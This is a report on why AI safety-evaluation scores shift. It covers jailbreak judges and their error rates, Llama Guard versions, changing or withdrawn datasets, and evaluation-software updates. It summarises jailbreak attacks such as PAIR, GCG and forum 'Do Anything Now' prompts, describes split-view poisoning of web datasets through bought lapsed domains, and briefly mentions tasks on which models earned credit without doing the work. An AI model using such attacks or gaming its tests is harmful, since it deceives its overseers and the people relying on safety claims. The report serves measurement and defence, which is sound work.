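The three procedures define success differently, so not all of this is judge error. Keyword matching counts any answer without a refusal phrase as a success. The classifier was trained on people's preferences between pairs of answers, covering both helpfulness and harmlessness, and the study counts a risk score above 0.5 as a success. Qwen3 assesses whether the answer refuses and how specific and convincing it is.

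The procedures also select answers differently when an attack produces several for the same request. Keyword matching counts a success if any answer lacks a refusal phrase. The classifier scores only one answer, which a separate model picks. Qwen3 scores all of them, and the highest score is kept. Nguyen and colleagues had no independent human labels for the individual answers, so they could not separate the effects of differing definitions, answer selection and scoring errors.

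The last column also warrants caution because Qwen3-30B wrote the prompts for PAP and guided PAIR's search, as well as judging the results. PAP then got the highest success rate from Qwen3 as judge, including 100% on Vicuna. The result may be real, but an independent judge would have made it more convincing.

The study includes one rough check against human judgment. In the experiment that sampled 100 answers per request from Llama 2, an author's informal reading gave a success rate of about 42%, compared with 50% from Qwen3, 80% from the classifier and 100% from keyword matching.

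The ranking of the models was much more stable than the ranking of the attacks. Averaged over the eight attacks, the success rate was highest against Vicuna, then Qwen3, then Llama 2 under all three procedures. One plausible reason is that each attack gives the answers a particular form, which affects how often a judge gets them wrong, whereas every model faced the same mixture of attacks.

### How often judges disagree with people

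*A Coin Flip for Safety* has 6,642 human labels. (Its introduction gives 6,442, but the two rounds of labelling covered 2,370 and 4,272 answers, which add up to 6,642.) The answers came from four open models, which received the requests directly or through one of four attacks: GCG, GCG-REINFORCE, Best-of-N and PAIR. The study tested Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, Llama Guard 3 and the HarmBench classifier as judges.

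To compare judges fairly, the researchers used a subset in which half the answers were harmful for every combination of model and attack, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. On answers to direct requests, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for Gemma 27B. Moving the threshold would not have helped much. On Llama's answers, JailJudge's probability of scoring a random harmful answer above a random harmless one ranged from 0.48 for GCG-REINFORCE to 0.64 for GCG, where 0.5 is chance.

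These figures describe unusually hard cases. To save effort, people labelled only answers that another judge, a fine-tuned version of StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. The paper reports that 78% of these were harmful and 22% harmless, but it seems to have swapped the percentages, because it counts 1,437 harmful answers and 5,205 harmless ones. It also describes fewer answers toward the harmful end of the rating scale, which fits the counts. StrongREJECT was therefore wrong about nearly four-fifths of the labelled answers. It was wrong about half of those in the balanced subset, since it had flagged every harmless answer there as harmful.

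A full test also contains many plain refusals, which are easy to judge. For example, a test might produce 900 plain refusals, 78 harmless answers that look harmful and 22 harmful answers. A judge that gets every refusal right and flips a coin for the other 100 answers is 95% accurate, so the "coin flip" headline would be misleading for this test. But the judge flags about 50 answers, so the reported rate is 5% when the true rate is 2.2%. High accuracy over a whole test can therefore hide a large error in the rate that the safety claim uses.

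Nobody labelled the answers that StrongREJECT had passed as safe, so the study doesn't measure how many harmful answers StrongREJECT missed. The study's proposed correction multiplies an attack's success rate by the share of flagged answers that people confirmed as harmful. This removes false positives but doesn't add back the harmful answers that StrongREJECT missed. In one comparison, the correction moved Best-of-N from the highest success rate to the lowest.

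Using several judges doesn't solve the problem. For some kinds of request, the four judges were nearly unanimous but consistently disagreed with the human labels. A tester who validates a new judge only against other judges may miss errors they share.

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) reports more favourable results. Mu tested six judges on two sets of human-labelled answers, JailbreakQR (400 answers, including refusals) and JailMeter-Eva (330 answers, no refusals). JADES, a judge that splits each request into smaller questions and scores the answer on each, did best on both sets, with false positive rates of 5.8% and 3.9%.

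People labelled 73 of the 330 JailMeter-Eva answers, or 22.1%, as successful attacks. Mu's percentages imply these counts for three of the judges:

| Judge | Caught, of 73 | Wrongly flagged, of 257 | Reported success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| JADES | 67 | 10 | 23.3% |
| StrongREJECT | 65 | 15 | 24.2% |
| JailbreakBench prompt | 55 | 30 | 25.8% |

The JailbreakBench prompt made three times as many false positives as JADES, but its reported rate is only 2.5 points higher because it also missed more of the successful attacks, which partly offset the false positives. This offset would disappear for a safer model, which would have few successful attacks to miss. With the same error rates and a true rate of 1%, JADES would report 4.8% and the JailbreakBench prompt 12.3%, so the model would pass a 5% limit with JADES but fail it with the JailbreakBench prompt.

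Mu ran five of the judges on the same underlying language model. This isolates the effect of their methods, but the error rates may not apply to the versions other researchers use. JADES and JailbreakQR have the same developers, so they may share assumptions about what counts as success. JADES also came first on the other dataset, which eases this concern because that dataset came from the developers of a competing judge.

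The HarmBench classifier agreed with people on 88.3% of JailbreakQR answers, far more than in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. The presence of refusals probably explains only part of the difference, because most judges in Mu's study were also fairly accurate on JailMeter-Eva, which contains no refusals. *A Coin Flip for Safety* used answers pre-selected by StrongREJECT, which probably explains part of the rest. Neither study's error rates can be put directly into the formula for a new test.

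### Successive versions of Llama Guard

Researchers can isolate the effect of a version change in Meta's Llama Guard by running the old and new versions on the same answers. In the *JailbreakBench* comparison, the original Llama Guard missed 60.9% of harmful answers and wrongly flagged 9.0% of harmless ones. Llama Guard 2 missed 10.9% but wrongly flagged 13.2%. For a model that gives harmful answers 10% of the time, the upgrade would raise the reported rate from 12.0% to 20.8%. More than half of that increase comes from catching harmful answers that the old version missed.

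Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, ran three versions on four sets of labelled answers. Their error rates and label counts imply these shares of answers flagged as harmful:

| Dataset | Harmful according to labels | Llama Guard 1 | Llama Guard 2 | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench answers | 45% | 31% | 46% | 63% |
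| SafeRLHF | 50% | 34% | 47% | 41% |
| BeaverTails | 55% | 34% | 37% | 32% |
| WildGuardMix | 17% | 6% | 12% | 14% |

On the HarmBench answers, the flagged share doubled over two upgrades of Llama Guard. Llama Guard 2 came within a percentage point of the correct share, but only because its errors offset each other. It missed 21.5% of the harmful answers and wrongly flagged 19.3% of the harmless ones. Llama Guard 3 missed only 3.7% of the harmful answers but wrongly flagged 35.3% of the harmless ones.

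Moving from version 2 to version 3 of Llama Guard raised the share of flagged answers by 17 points on HarmBench and lowered it by about 5 points on SafeRLHF and BeaverTails. A tester therefore can't convert old scores into new ones by adding a fixed amount.

Llama Guard 3's performance as a judge also depended on which model wrote the answers. On a scale that combines missed harm and false alarms, where 100 is perfect, it scored 60 on answers from Llama 2 and 91 on answers from Starling, another open model. These scores are rough because the groups had only 69 and 37 answers, respectively.

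Developers' own tests can suggest a different result. Meta's model card, reproduced on Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B* page, reports much lower false positive rates for version 3 than for version 2 on an internal test set. A tester who relied on the card would have expected the flagged share to change less than it did on HarmBench, or even to fall. The two results don't contradict each other, because the test sets differ.

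According to the Llama Guard 4 model card hosted by NVIDIA, the classifier catches 69% of harmful English outputs and wrongly flags 11% of harmless ones in Meta's own test. The improvements listed on the card imply 65% and 14% for version 3. If 10% of a model's outputs were actually harmful, switching from version 3 to version 4 would lower the reported rate of harmful outputs from 19.1% to 16.8%, even though version 4 catches more of them.

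Newer versions of Llama Guard sometimes catch less harm than older ones. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested them on examples that violate the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. The original Llama Guard caught 16%, version 2 caught 64%, the main model of version 3 caught 33% and version 4 caught 6%. A developer who used Llama Guard to test a model for privacy violations could have seen the reported rate fall sharply after an upgrade, even though the model had not improved.

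### Comparisons hold up better than thresholds

Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, studied how much of a protected model's refusing comes from its guard model rather than the model itself. In part of the study, they scored answers with OpenAI's gpt-5-nano, then rescored the same stored answers with the larger gpt-5-mini. Rescoring lowered the attack success rate by an average of 6.8 points over 60 test conditions, with changes ranging from a drop of 22 points to a rise of 1. The average drop was 12.3 points for models without a defence, where success rates were high.

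Many of the tests compared an attack sent as text with the same attack accompanied by an irrelevant image. The models used a defence called ECSO, which does nothing unless there is an image. These are some of the results, with the success rate for text alone first and the rate with the image second:

| Model and attack | gpt-5-nano as judge | Drop | gpt-5-mini as judge | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
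| Gemini 2.0 Flash, code | 79% → 32% | 47 | 68% → 21% | 47 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, code | 68% → 21% | 47 | 55% → 12% | 43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, logic | 59% → 13% | 46 | 39% → 10% | 29 |
| GPT-4o mini, code | 68% → 4% | 64 | 54% → 1% | 53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, logic | 56% → 41% | 15 | 52% → 28% | 24 |

Under both judges, the success rate was lower with the image in all nine comparisons where it wasn't already close to zero. The size of the drop was less consistent. With the new judge, it shrank by more than a third for Flash-Lite and grew by more than half for Claude. A claim that a model stays under a fixed limit could easily have changed. If the limit were 15%, Gemini 2.5 Flash with the image would fail under gpt-5-nano, at 21%, and pass under gpt-5-mini, at 12%.

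The formula explains why the direction tends to survive. If a judge has the same error rates on both sides of a comparison, subtracting one reported rate from the other gives

$$p_A - p_B = (\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})(\alpha_A - \alpha_B)$$

Subtracting one score from the other cancels the false positives that inflated both, apart from their effect on J. With the two judges from the first example, a true difference of 10 points appears as 8.8 points with the old version and 8.0 with the new one, while the absolute score moves from 10.8% to 18%. The direction of the difference can be wrong only if the judge does worse than chance or its error rates differ between the two sides of the comparison.

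Zhang and colleagues had three more judges from different companies score a set of stored answers. Their scores all showed the effect in the same direction as gpt-5-nano's, but the absolute levels differed by a factor of two to four. Much of the disagreement was over answers that outlined an attack without the working harmful content. People might disagree about those answers too, so anyone making a safety claim needs to state whether they count.

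Even the same judge can give different verdicts on the same answers. When Zhang and colleagues had it score two identical sets of 100 answers, between 3 and 7 verdicts changed, but most of the changes cancelled out, so the overall rate moved by only a point. A tester who changes judges should allow for this much disagreement before attributing any to the new judge.

Rankings of many models also seem fairly robust to a change of judge. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) scored 79 models with a keyword judge and with GPT-4o mini. The keyword judge counted more jailbreaks as successful, but the two rankings had a correlation of 0.87, where 1 means the same order. That is enough to separate the safest models from the least safe, though models ranked close together may swap places.

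A comparison is therefore most likely to hold under a different judge if both sides get the same prompts, are scored by the same judge, and produce similar kinds of answers. Comparisons of two snapshots of a model under the same attack usually meet these conditions. Comparisons of different attacks often don't, as the table from Nguyen and colleagues shows, and comparisons of models with very different styles may not either. In those cases, the tester needs human labels for answers from both sides.

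A judge's errors can cancel when two scores are compared, but not when one score is compared with a fixed limit. To claim that fewer than 5% of a model's answers are harmful, a developer needs the judge's error rates, measured on a human-labelled sample from the same test with enough harmless answers to estimate the false positive rate precisely. Without those error rates, the developer can only say that a particular version of a particular judge flagged fewer than 5%, and a new judge may flag a different share.

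## How do published datasets and attack sets change?

Comparisons between models are most reliable when the models get the same prompts, but using a dataset of the same name doesn't guarantee that. The owner can edit the files, delete items, restrict access or withdraw the dataset. If the dataset is a list of web addresses, the owners of those websites can also change what users download, usually without knowing that the dataset exists.

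### Edits under an unchanged name

Hugging Face hosted 810,087 dataset repositories on 3 February 2026, according to *Beyond Visibility and Technical Reuse* (2026). A test that loads one of them by name alone gets the current version of its main branch, with any corrections to labels or deletions of duplicates the owner has made. A commit hash identifies each version, but a tester who didn't record it may not know which version produced last year's score.

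MTEB, a benchmark for models that turn text into lists of numbers, ties each dataset to a specific revision, and its maintainers issue a new version when they find mislabelled or duplicated items (*Maintaining MTEB*, 2025).

No published study appears to have measured how often datasets on Hugging Face change or disappear. *From Bugs to Benchmarks* (2025) provides the closest figures, from a survey of software defect datasets, most of them on GitHub. Its percentages imply that of 143 datasets that researchers released with their papers, 115 were still available and unchanged, 18 had changed and 10 had disappeared. If the same rates apply to attack sets, about one in five has changed or disappeared. This is a guess based on another field, and attack sets may change more often because people have more reasons to object to them.

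A dataset can also become hard to use while its files stay the same. Version 4.0 of Hugging Face's dataset-loading library, released in July 2025, stopped running the Python scripts that some datasets need. A test that uses one of these datasets now fails unless the tester keeps an older version of the library or somebody converts the files.

### AdvBench: 520 prompts or 50

The full AdvBench attack set has 520 harmful requests, many of them nearly the same. *The AI Safety Illusion* found that over 70% of the requests had similarity scores above 0.9, and more than 11% had scores above 0.99. Two requests can score 0.9 without being duplicates, because all of them are short instructions to do something harmful. But AdvBench was far more repetitive than a set of school mathematics problems of the same size.

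Near-duplicate requests make a single weakness count many times. Suppose 100 of the 520 requests ask for bomb-making instructions in slightly different words, and a developer trains the model to refuse exactly those. The attack success rate could fall by up to 19 percentage points, even though the developer fixed only one problem.

Many researchers therefore use the 50-request subset that the PAIR paper adopted in 2023. Nguyen and colleagues used it in October 2026 because it leaves out duplicates and near-duplicates. If only three of the 50 requests concern bombs, the same fix lowers the rate by at most 6 percentage points.

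The subset's own drawback is its small size. If a model gives no harmful answers to 50 requests sampled at random from the ones that matter, the 95% upper limit on the true rate of harmful answers is still 5.8%, so even a perfect result can't support a claim that the rate is below 5%. With no harmful answers to 520 independent requests, the limit would be 0.6%, but the full set contains near-duplicates, which are not independent, so it provides less evidence than its size suggests.

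Both sets are called AdvBench, so a reader who sees "12% on AdvBench" needs to know which one the developer used before comparing that figure with another.

### TruthfulQA's answer options

In January 2025, TruthfulQA's developers released a new multiple-choice version because the old one allowed a shortcut. The old version paired one correct answer with four or five incorrect ones. Testers were originally supposed to show the model only the question and compute how likely it was to produce each answer. Over time, it became common to show the model all the options and ask it to choose.

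Many of the incorrect answers in the original version were paraphrases of each other, because the developers had written them as reference answers for grading free-form responses. A model could therefore do much better than chance by picking the odd one out, without knowing whether it was true. Alex Turner, an AI researcher, had drawn attention to the problem. In the new version, the model sees one correct answer and one incorrect answer, which the developers chose by hand to match in format and length where possible.

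The developers tested models on both versions, found similar performance, and concluded that past results were probably valid. One of their arguments is weak. Nearly all models scored higher on the new version, and the developers infer from this that the extra options had not helped much. But guessing gives 50% with two options and at most 20% with five, so scores should rise anyway. A model that knows half the answers and guesses the rest would get 75% with two options and 60% with five.

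A score could therefore rise from 60% to 75% because a developer switched versions, not because the model became more truthful. The benchmark's developers recommend the new version because future models may exploit the shortcut, even if past ones mostly didn't.

### Jailbreaks from forums

Some attack sets come from people who write jailbreaks for fun or profit. *Do Anything Now* (2024) analysed 1,405 jailbreak prompts that appeared between December 2022 and December 2023, and identified 131 communities behind them. The researchers extracted prompts from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and existing datasets. They used the labels that users had given the prompts, converted everything to one format and had people check the results.

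There must be at least two versions of the "Do Anything Now" prompt collection. The paper first appeared in August 2023, so the original collection could not have included the prompts from September to December. If a later paper cites only the "Do Anything Now" prompts, readers can't tell which version it used.

The collection is also difficult to check against its original sources. Users and moderators can delete posts on Reddit and Discord, and a prompt-sharing website can close. Once a post is gone, the researchers' copy is the main evidence of what it contained and when it appeared.

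### Datasets made of links

Most attack sets are small text files, which anyone can copy. Large image datasets often contain only web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the images separately, because including them would take too much storage or raise copyright and privacy problems. Safety claims can depend on these datasets when developers use them to train image classifiers or to test models that accept images.

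Links decay. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) points out that the owner of an address can take an image down or replace it with another. Several teams have counted what remained when they downloaded such datasets:

| Dataset | Time of check | Still downloadable | Identical to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M, images | September 2022 | 91% | not reported |
| Conceptual Captions 3M, images | 2023 | 88% | 33% |
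| OBELICS, documents with images | June 2024 | 50% | not reported |
| DataComp, images | April 2026 | 76% | not reported |
| RefinedGAW, web pages | August 2026 | 36% | 5% |
| RefinedGAW, PDFs | August 2026 | 40% | 8% |

The LAION-400M figure comes from *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025). Girrbach and colleagues considered the remaining 376 million image-caption pairs sufficient for their research.

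The OBELICS figure from *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data* (2025) is low partly because the team discarded any document with a missing image. If 80% of images survive, only about half of three-image documents remain complete.

*A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) reports that its team had tried 372 million DataComp addresses by 3 April 2026 and kept only 40% of them, mostly because it also rejected small images. A team with a different size limit would get a different dataset from the same list.

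*RefinedGAW* (Idahl, Astappiev and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed check, an attempt to re-download samples of German university web pages and PDFs that a crawler had first saved between 2012 and 2025. The team could still download 75% of the web pages first saved in June 2025 but only 19% of those from February 2013.

Even an unchanged file did not always produce the same text. Of the PDFs that Idahl and colleagues could download, 56% matched the archived files byte for byte. But only 36% of these gave identical text when the team extracted it again, because the software that reads text from page images varies in its output. A developer who keeps only the PDFs may therefore be unable to recreate the prompts taken from them.

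Some tools hide these losses by replacing missing items. *Theia* (2026) describes a downloader for Incidents1M, a dataset of images of disasters and accidents. When a link fails permanently, the program replaces it with another from a reserve of 1.7 million, so the team still gets exactly 100,000 images. Someone who repeats the download a year later will also get 100,000 images, but a different set.

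The items that go missing from a dataset of links are not a random sample, so their loss can change a safety score. Suppose a test has 1,000 linked images, and a model responds harmfully to 8% of the 200 graphic ones and 1% of the other 800. The overall rate is 2.4%. If websites delete half of the graphic images and none of the others, the rate falls to 1.8%, although the model hasn't changed.

### Split-view poisoning

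An attacker can exploit the same weakness. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls this split-view poisoning, because the dataset's curator and its later users see different content at the same address.

The attack starts when a website's owner stops paying for its domain name. The attacker buys the domain and puts a new image at the address listed in the dataset. Anyone who downloads the dataset after that gets the attacker's image with the original caption. The attacker does not need access to the dataset or to know when people will download it.

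Carlini and colleagues estimated that, at Google Domains' July 2023 prices, an attacker could buy enough lapsed domains for $60 a year to control at least 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, or about 40,000. Domain prices and the list of lapsed domains have since changed, so the estimate is out of date.

To test the effect, they trained an image model on their own copy of LAION-400M, in which they had replaced 1,000 images. The replacements made the model misidentify a chosen image 60% of the time. In a second experiment, more than 90% of attempts made the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, classify a chosen image as unsafe. This result matters most for safety claims because it shows that someone who controls a few addresses could change a classifier's output.

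The team also bought some lapsed domains and recorded who requested files from them, but served no images. They counted more than 800 dataset downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They looked for signs of a real attack and found none. The one suspicious case they found in Conceptual Captions 3M was a domain whose new owner answered every image request with an advertisement.

The defence is to publish a hash of each image so that the downloader can reject any file that doesn't match. The maintainers of six datasets, including LAION-400M, have since added hashes, and the most popular download program can check them. When Carlini and colleagues updated their study, three large datasets released since the original version, including OBELICS, had no hashes.

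Hash checks also reject images that have changed harmlessly. When the team downloaded Conceptual Captions 3M again in 2023, 2.9 million of the original 3.3 million images were online, but only 1.1 million matched the 2018 files exactly. Websites often resize or re-encode images, which changes their hashes. Unless somebody kept the original images, users who rely on hashes to prevent this attack would lose about two-thirds of this dataset.

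Keeping a copy doesn't help if an attacker changes the data before the curator makes the copy. Many developers train models on Wikipedia's regular snapshots, and an attacker can predict when each article will enter a snapshot. False text added just before then will stay in the snapshot even if editors remove it from the live page minutes later. Carlini and colleagues estimated that such edits could reach 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles, though they expected blocks on the attacker's accounts to reduce this considerably.

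### LAION-5B and its replacement

Owners sometimes withdraw a dataset without notice. LAION-5B listed more than 5.85 billion image addresses with captions, and developers used it to train Stable Diffusion and other image generators. In December 2023, Stanford researcher David Thiel reported that it included links to child sexual abuse material. According to the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the study mainly compared digital fingerprints of the images with databases of known material, so that researchers did not have to view them.

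LAION (2023), the non-profit that maintains the dataset, responded on 19 December with a public notice, *Safety Review for LAION 5B*. It took the dataset offline the same day and urged users to delete or clean their copies. LAION complained that it had learned of the findings from the press only a day before the report came out.

On 30 August 2024, LAION (2024) announced a replacement for LAION-5B in *Releasing Re-LAION-5B*. It found the illegal links by comparing hashes of the listed images and web addresses with 16 million hashes from child protection organisations. It could do this without opening any images because it had computed its own hashes in 2023 to defend against split-view poisoning. It removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 that Stanford had identified. Many of the removed links probably no longer worked.

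The replacement differs from the original by far more than 2,236 links. It comes in two versions, and LAION estimates that its automatic filters removed about 65 million further entries that seemed unsafe from one version and 176 million from the other. These removals don't explain the whole difference, because LAION gives the new total as 5.53 billion, over 300 million below the old one.

People who hold the old list can delete every entry that is missing from the new one. Because the missing entries include millions of harmless links, comparing the two lists does not reveal the few illegal ones.

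Researchers can no longer repeat work on the original LAION-5B using a copy from an official source. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) represents natural photographs with 10,000 images from the more heavily filtered version of Re-LAION-5B, chosen after checking that each link still worked. The paper first describes them as a sample from LAION-5B and discloses the substitution only in the next lines.

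### NudeNet

NudeNet is both a collection of more than 700,000 images and a widely used nudity classifier trained on them. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection reported in an October 2025 press release, *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset*, that the collection contained nearly 680 images the centre knew or suspected to be child sexual abuse material or other harmful images of minors. Academic Torrents, a site for sharing research data, had offered the collection since June 2019. The centre sent the site a removal notice, and the identified images are no longer available there.

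The classifier matters more for safety claims than the images do. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection found more than 250 academic works that cited or used the collection or a classifier trained on it. Of the 50 it examined more closely, 13 had used the images and 29 had relied on the classifier.

The discovery doesn't change the classifier's outputs, so anyone who has its weights can still reproduce old scores. But outsiders who want to know why it makes particular mistakes would need the training images, and an old copy of the collection may contain illegal ones. The centre searched only for material it already knew about, so even a copy without the 680 images may still contain illegal material.

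Owners can also retire a test. Scale AI's *Adversarial Robustness* ranked models by their responses to 1,000 human-written attack prompts, and its page now labels the ranking as deprecated since January 2025. A safety claim that cites the ranking refers to a test Scale AI no longer maintains.

### Keeping a copy when the law or ethics call for deletion

The simplest protection against all these changes is to keep a complete copy, but the copy also preserves anything people later want removed. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) examined DataComp CommonPool, a list of 12.8 billion images and captions. The study found credit card and passport numbers, and estimated that at least 136,000 of the images showed people's CVs. The curators had tried to blur faces automatically, but the study estimated that the software missed at least 100 million faces.

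People can ask to have their data removed from a dataset, but first they have to discover that it is there. Removal affects only future downloads, and users had already downloaded the DataComp datasets 2.2 million times. Hong and colleagues also describe a person who found their own medical records in LAION-5B and asked for their removal. One of the dataset's creators replied that the website hosting the images was responsible for removing them.

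Copies can also circulate under other names. *DIPBox* (2026) compared datasets of brain tumour images on Hugging Face and found exact duplicates in datasets with different licences, and the more permissive ones did not mention an earlier source. Someone who deletes the original may never learn that these copies exist.

Custodians have tried several compromises:

| Approach | Example | What an outsider can check later |
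|---|---|---|
| Publish addresses or identifiers without the content | RefinedGAW, SURGE | Only items that are still online |
| Keep old versions and apply removals only to the newest | MONET | The old data, including items since removed |
| Let approved researchers see a full private copy | RefinedGAW | Everything, if the custodian agrees |
| Release a cleaned version to registered users | Re-LAION-5B | Everything except the removed entries |

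Idahl and colleagues publish only an index of their German texts because European copyright law is clearer about analysing such material than about redistributing it. They may give named researchers temporary access to the full texts for non-commercial replication if those researchers don't pass the texts on. They also mention a proposed legal right to share research datasets for verification, which would remove much of the difficulty.

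*SURGE* (2026), a dataset of social media posts, combines identifiers with a public list of changes. With each new version, the maintainers report how many removal requests they have applied and how many posts have disappeared from the platforms since the last version. This lets readers see how much of the data is gone, even though they can't see the posts themselves.

*MONET* (2026), a dataset for training image generators, is the best of these for reproducibility because its maintainers keep older versions available on Hugging Face. It is probably the worst for privacy because they apply corrections and removals only to the latest version. A photograph removed at someone's request remains in the older ones.

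How much of an old version to keep depends on what the dataset contains. An attack set like AdvBench has only a few hundred short, artificial requests, so keeping every version takes almost no storage and rarely affects anyone's privacy. Jailbreaks from forums may include usernames and other people's text, which is a reason to remove the names and restrict access to the originals. A developer cannot keep a private copy of child abuse images for reproducibility. It can keep at most a hash of each removed file and a note of how many items the test lost.

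## How do updates to evaluation libraries change scores?

A score can also change because of the software that runs the test. The evaluation library words the prompt, gives the model its tools, stops it when time runs out and extracts its answer, and the library's developers revise this code all the time. The UK AI Security Institute's *Changelog* for its library, Inspect, lists 24 releases between 16 September and 31 October 2026. Most of the changes fix crashes or add support for new models, but some can move scores:

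| Part of the library | Change in Inspect | Date | Scores it can move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer parser | Counts multiple-choice letters written in bold or brackets, which it used to mark wrong | 16 September | Models that format their answers this way |
| Scoring formula | Counts repeated words when measuring overlap with a reference answer | 25 September | Answers with repeated words, up or down |
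| Default judge | Uses the correct model as judge when one test covers several models | 29 September | Some tests graded by a language model |
| Dataset loader | Treats a shuffle setting of 0 as an instruction to shuffle | 6 October | Tests that use only the first part of a dataset |
| Prompt template | Keeps text in front of images if the test's author put it there | 9 October | Tests that combine text and images |
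| Timeout | Counts some calls towards working time that it used to leave out | 21 October | Agents that run close to a time limit |
| Tool scaffold | Rejects mouse clicks outside the screen, which used to land on its edge | 25 October | Tests in which a model operates a computer |

The changelog doesn't include estimates of how much these changes moved real scores, and the effect would vary by test. Suppose a model picks the right option for 80% of the questions in a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and puts one answer letter in ten in bold, whether or not the answer is right. The old parser gives it 72% and the new one 80%. The model looks more dangerous after the upgrade only because the old parser marked its bolded correct answers as wrong. A model that never uses bold gets the same score from both parsers, so the bug also distorts comparisons between models.

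Some bugs are harder to spot in a final score. Until 6 October, if a tester ran Hugging Face models with several requests at once, Inspect could use the first request's model and settings for others that specified different ones. A tester comparing two models this way could have been comparing two sets of answers from the same model.

### METR's revised time horizons

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has documented the effect of a library update unusually well. In January 2026, it changed both its tasks and its evaluation library, then published the old and new estimates, along with extra runs that help to separate the effects of the two changes.

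The measure is called time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that an AI agent would complete with a given reliability. METR expects an agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours to succeed half the time at tasks that take an expert two hours. The agent usually finishes such a task faster than the expert. Most of METR's tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity.

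Time horizon measures ability, so a developer can use it in a safety case to argue that a model is too weak to cause a certain harm on its own. For example, the developer might argue that a model can't run a long cyberattack unaided because it fails at most software projects that take a skilled person more than a few hours. METR tends to prioritize evaluations used to assess the risks of autonomous AI.

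The new version, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks instead of 170. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, so 102 of the 228 carried over unchanged. It removed or revised tasks mostly because their descriptions were confusing, their scoring contained errors, or a model could easily earn credit without doing the work. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, though METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 and estimated the rest. METR also moved from Vivaria, a library it had built, to Inspect.

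These are some of the resulting 50% time horizons, in minutes:

| Model | Time Horizon 1 | Time Horizon 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

If a developer had promised extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above three hours (a hypothetical limit), the update would have moved GPT-5 from below the limit to above it.

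METR points out that the new estimates generally fall within the old confidence intervals, such as GPT-5's interval of 68 to 281 minutes. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 is an exception, with a new estimate of 3.6 minutes against an old interval of 4.0 to 16.1. Falling within the old interval is also a lenient test, because the intervals show how much an estimate might vary with an entirely new set of tasks, and the old and new sets share many tasks.

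Progress now looks faster because the horizon estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones. For models released since 2023, the time it takes the longest horizon to double fell from 165 to 131 days. That raises the implied growth from about 4.6-fold to about 6.9-fold a year, so METR's description of the change as 20% faster progress understates it.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, called the faster estimates the most relevant news from the update for people who follow AI. But METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so the new trend measures a slightly different quantity, even though the models were the same.

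METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 Time Horizon 1 scores. Some of the remaining models were no longer available. Others, such as GPT-2 and GPT-3, would have needed major changes to the scaffold, the code that prompts a model and connects it to its tools. METR skipped others because they had been far behind the best models when they were released. To draw a trend from 2019 onwards, METR combined the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with the new ones for later models. The doubling time over the whole period was 196 days, as before, but that agreement depends partly on scores that METR had not updated.

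### New tasks or new software?

METR ran three models on both sets of tasks in both libraries. Their time horizons, in minutes, were:

| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

METR concludes that the move to Inspect explains a relatively small share of the changes. That fits the results on the new tasks, where the two libraries give nearly the same estimates. On the old tasks, however, the move lowered the estimate for o3 by 17% and the one for GPT-4o by 35%.

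The effect of the new tasks also depends on the library. They raised o3's horizon by 23% in Vivaria and by 53% in Inspect. If METR had published only the first and last columns, readers would have seen a 27% rise for o3 but could not have told how much of it came from the tasks and how much from the library.

Chance accounts for some of this. METR ran two more models in both libraries on the old tasks only, and the result for one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, rose from 122 minutes in Vivaria to 164 in Inspect, even though its scores on individual tasks did not differ significantly between the libraries. GPT-4o and o3 did score significantly higher on individual tasks in Vivaria. METR suspects that Vivaria's scaffold helped these two models perform slightly better.

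This comparison did not include the models with the largest changes, so we don't know how much of GPT-5's 55% change came from the software. Results for the three models in the table suggest that the tasks contributed more. The move to Inspect can't explain the 35% drop for the March 2023 version of GPT-4, because METR ran it on the new tasks in Vivaria before the model became unavailable.

### A mistake in the analysis code

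METR revised its estimates again on 3 March 2026, this time because of a mistake in its statistics. To estimate a time horizon, METR fits a curve to each model's successes and failures:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a person needs for the task, $h$ is the model's 50% time horizon, and $\beta$ is the slope, which determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The code used regularisation, which penalised steep slopes and made every curve slightly too flat.

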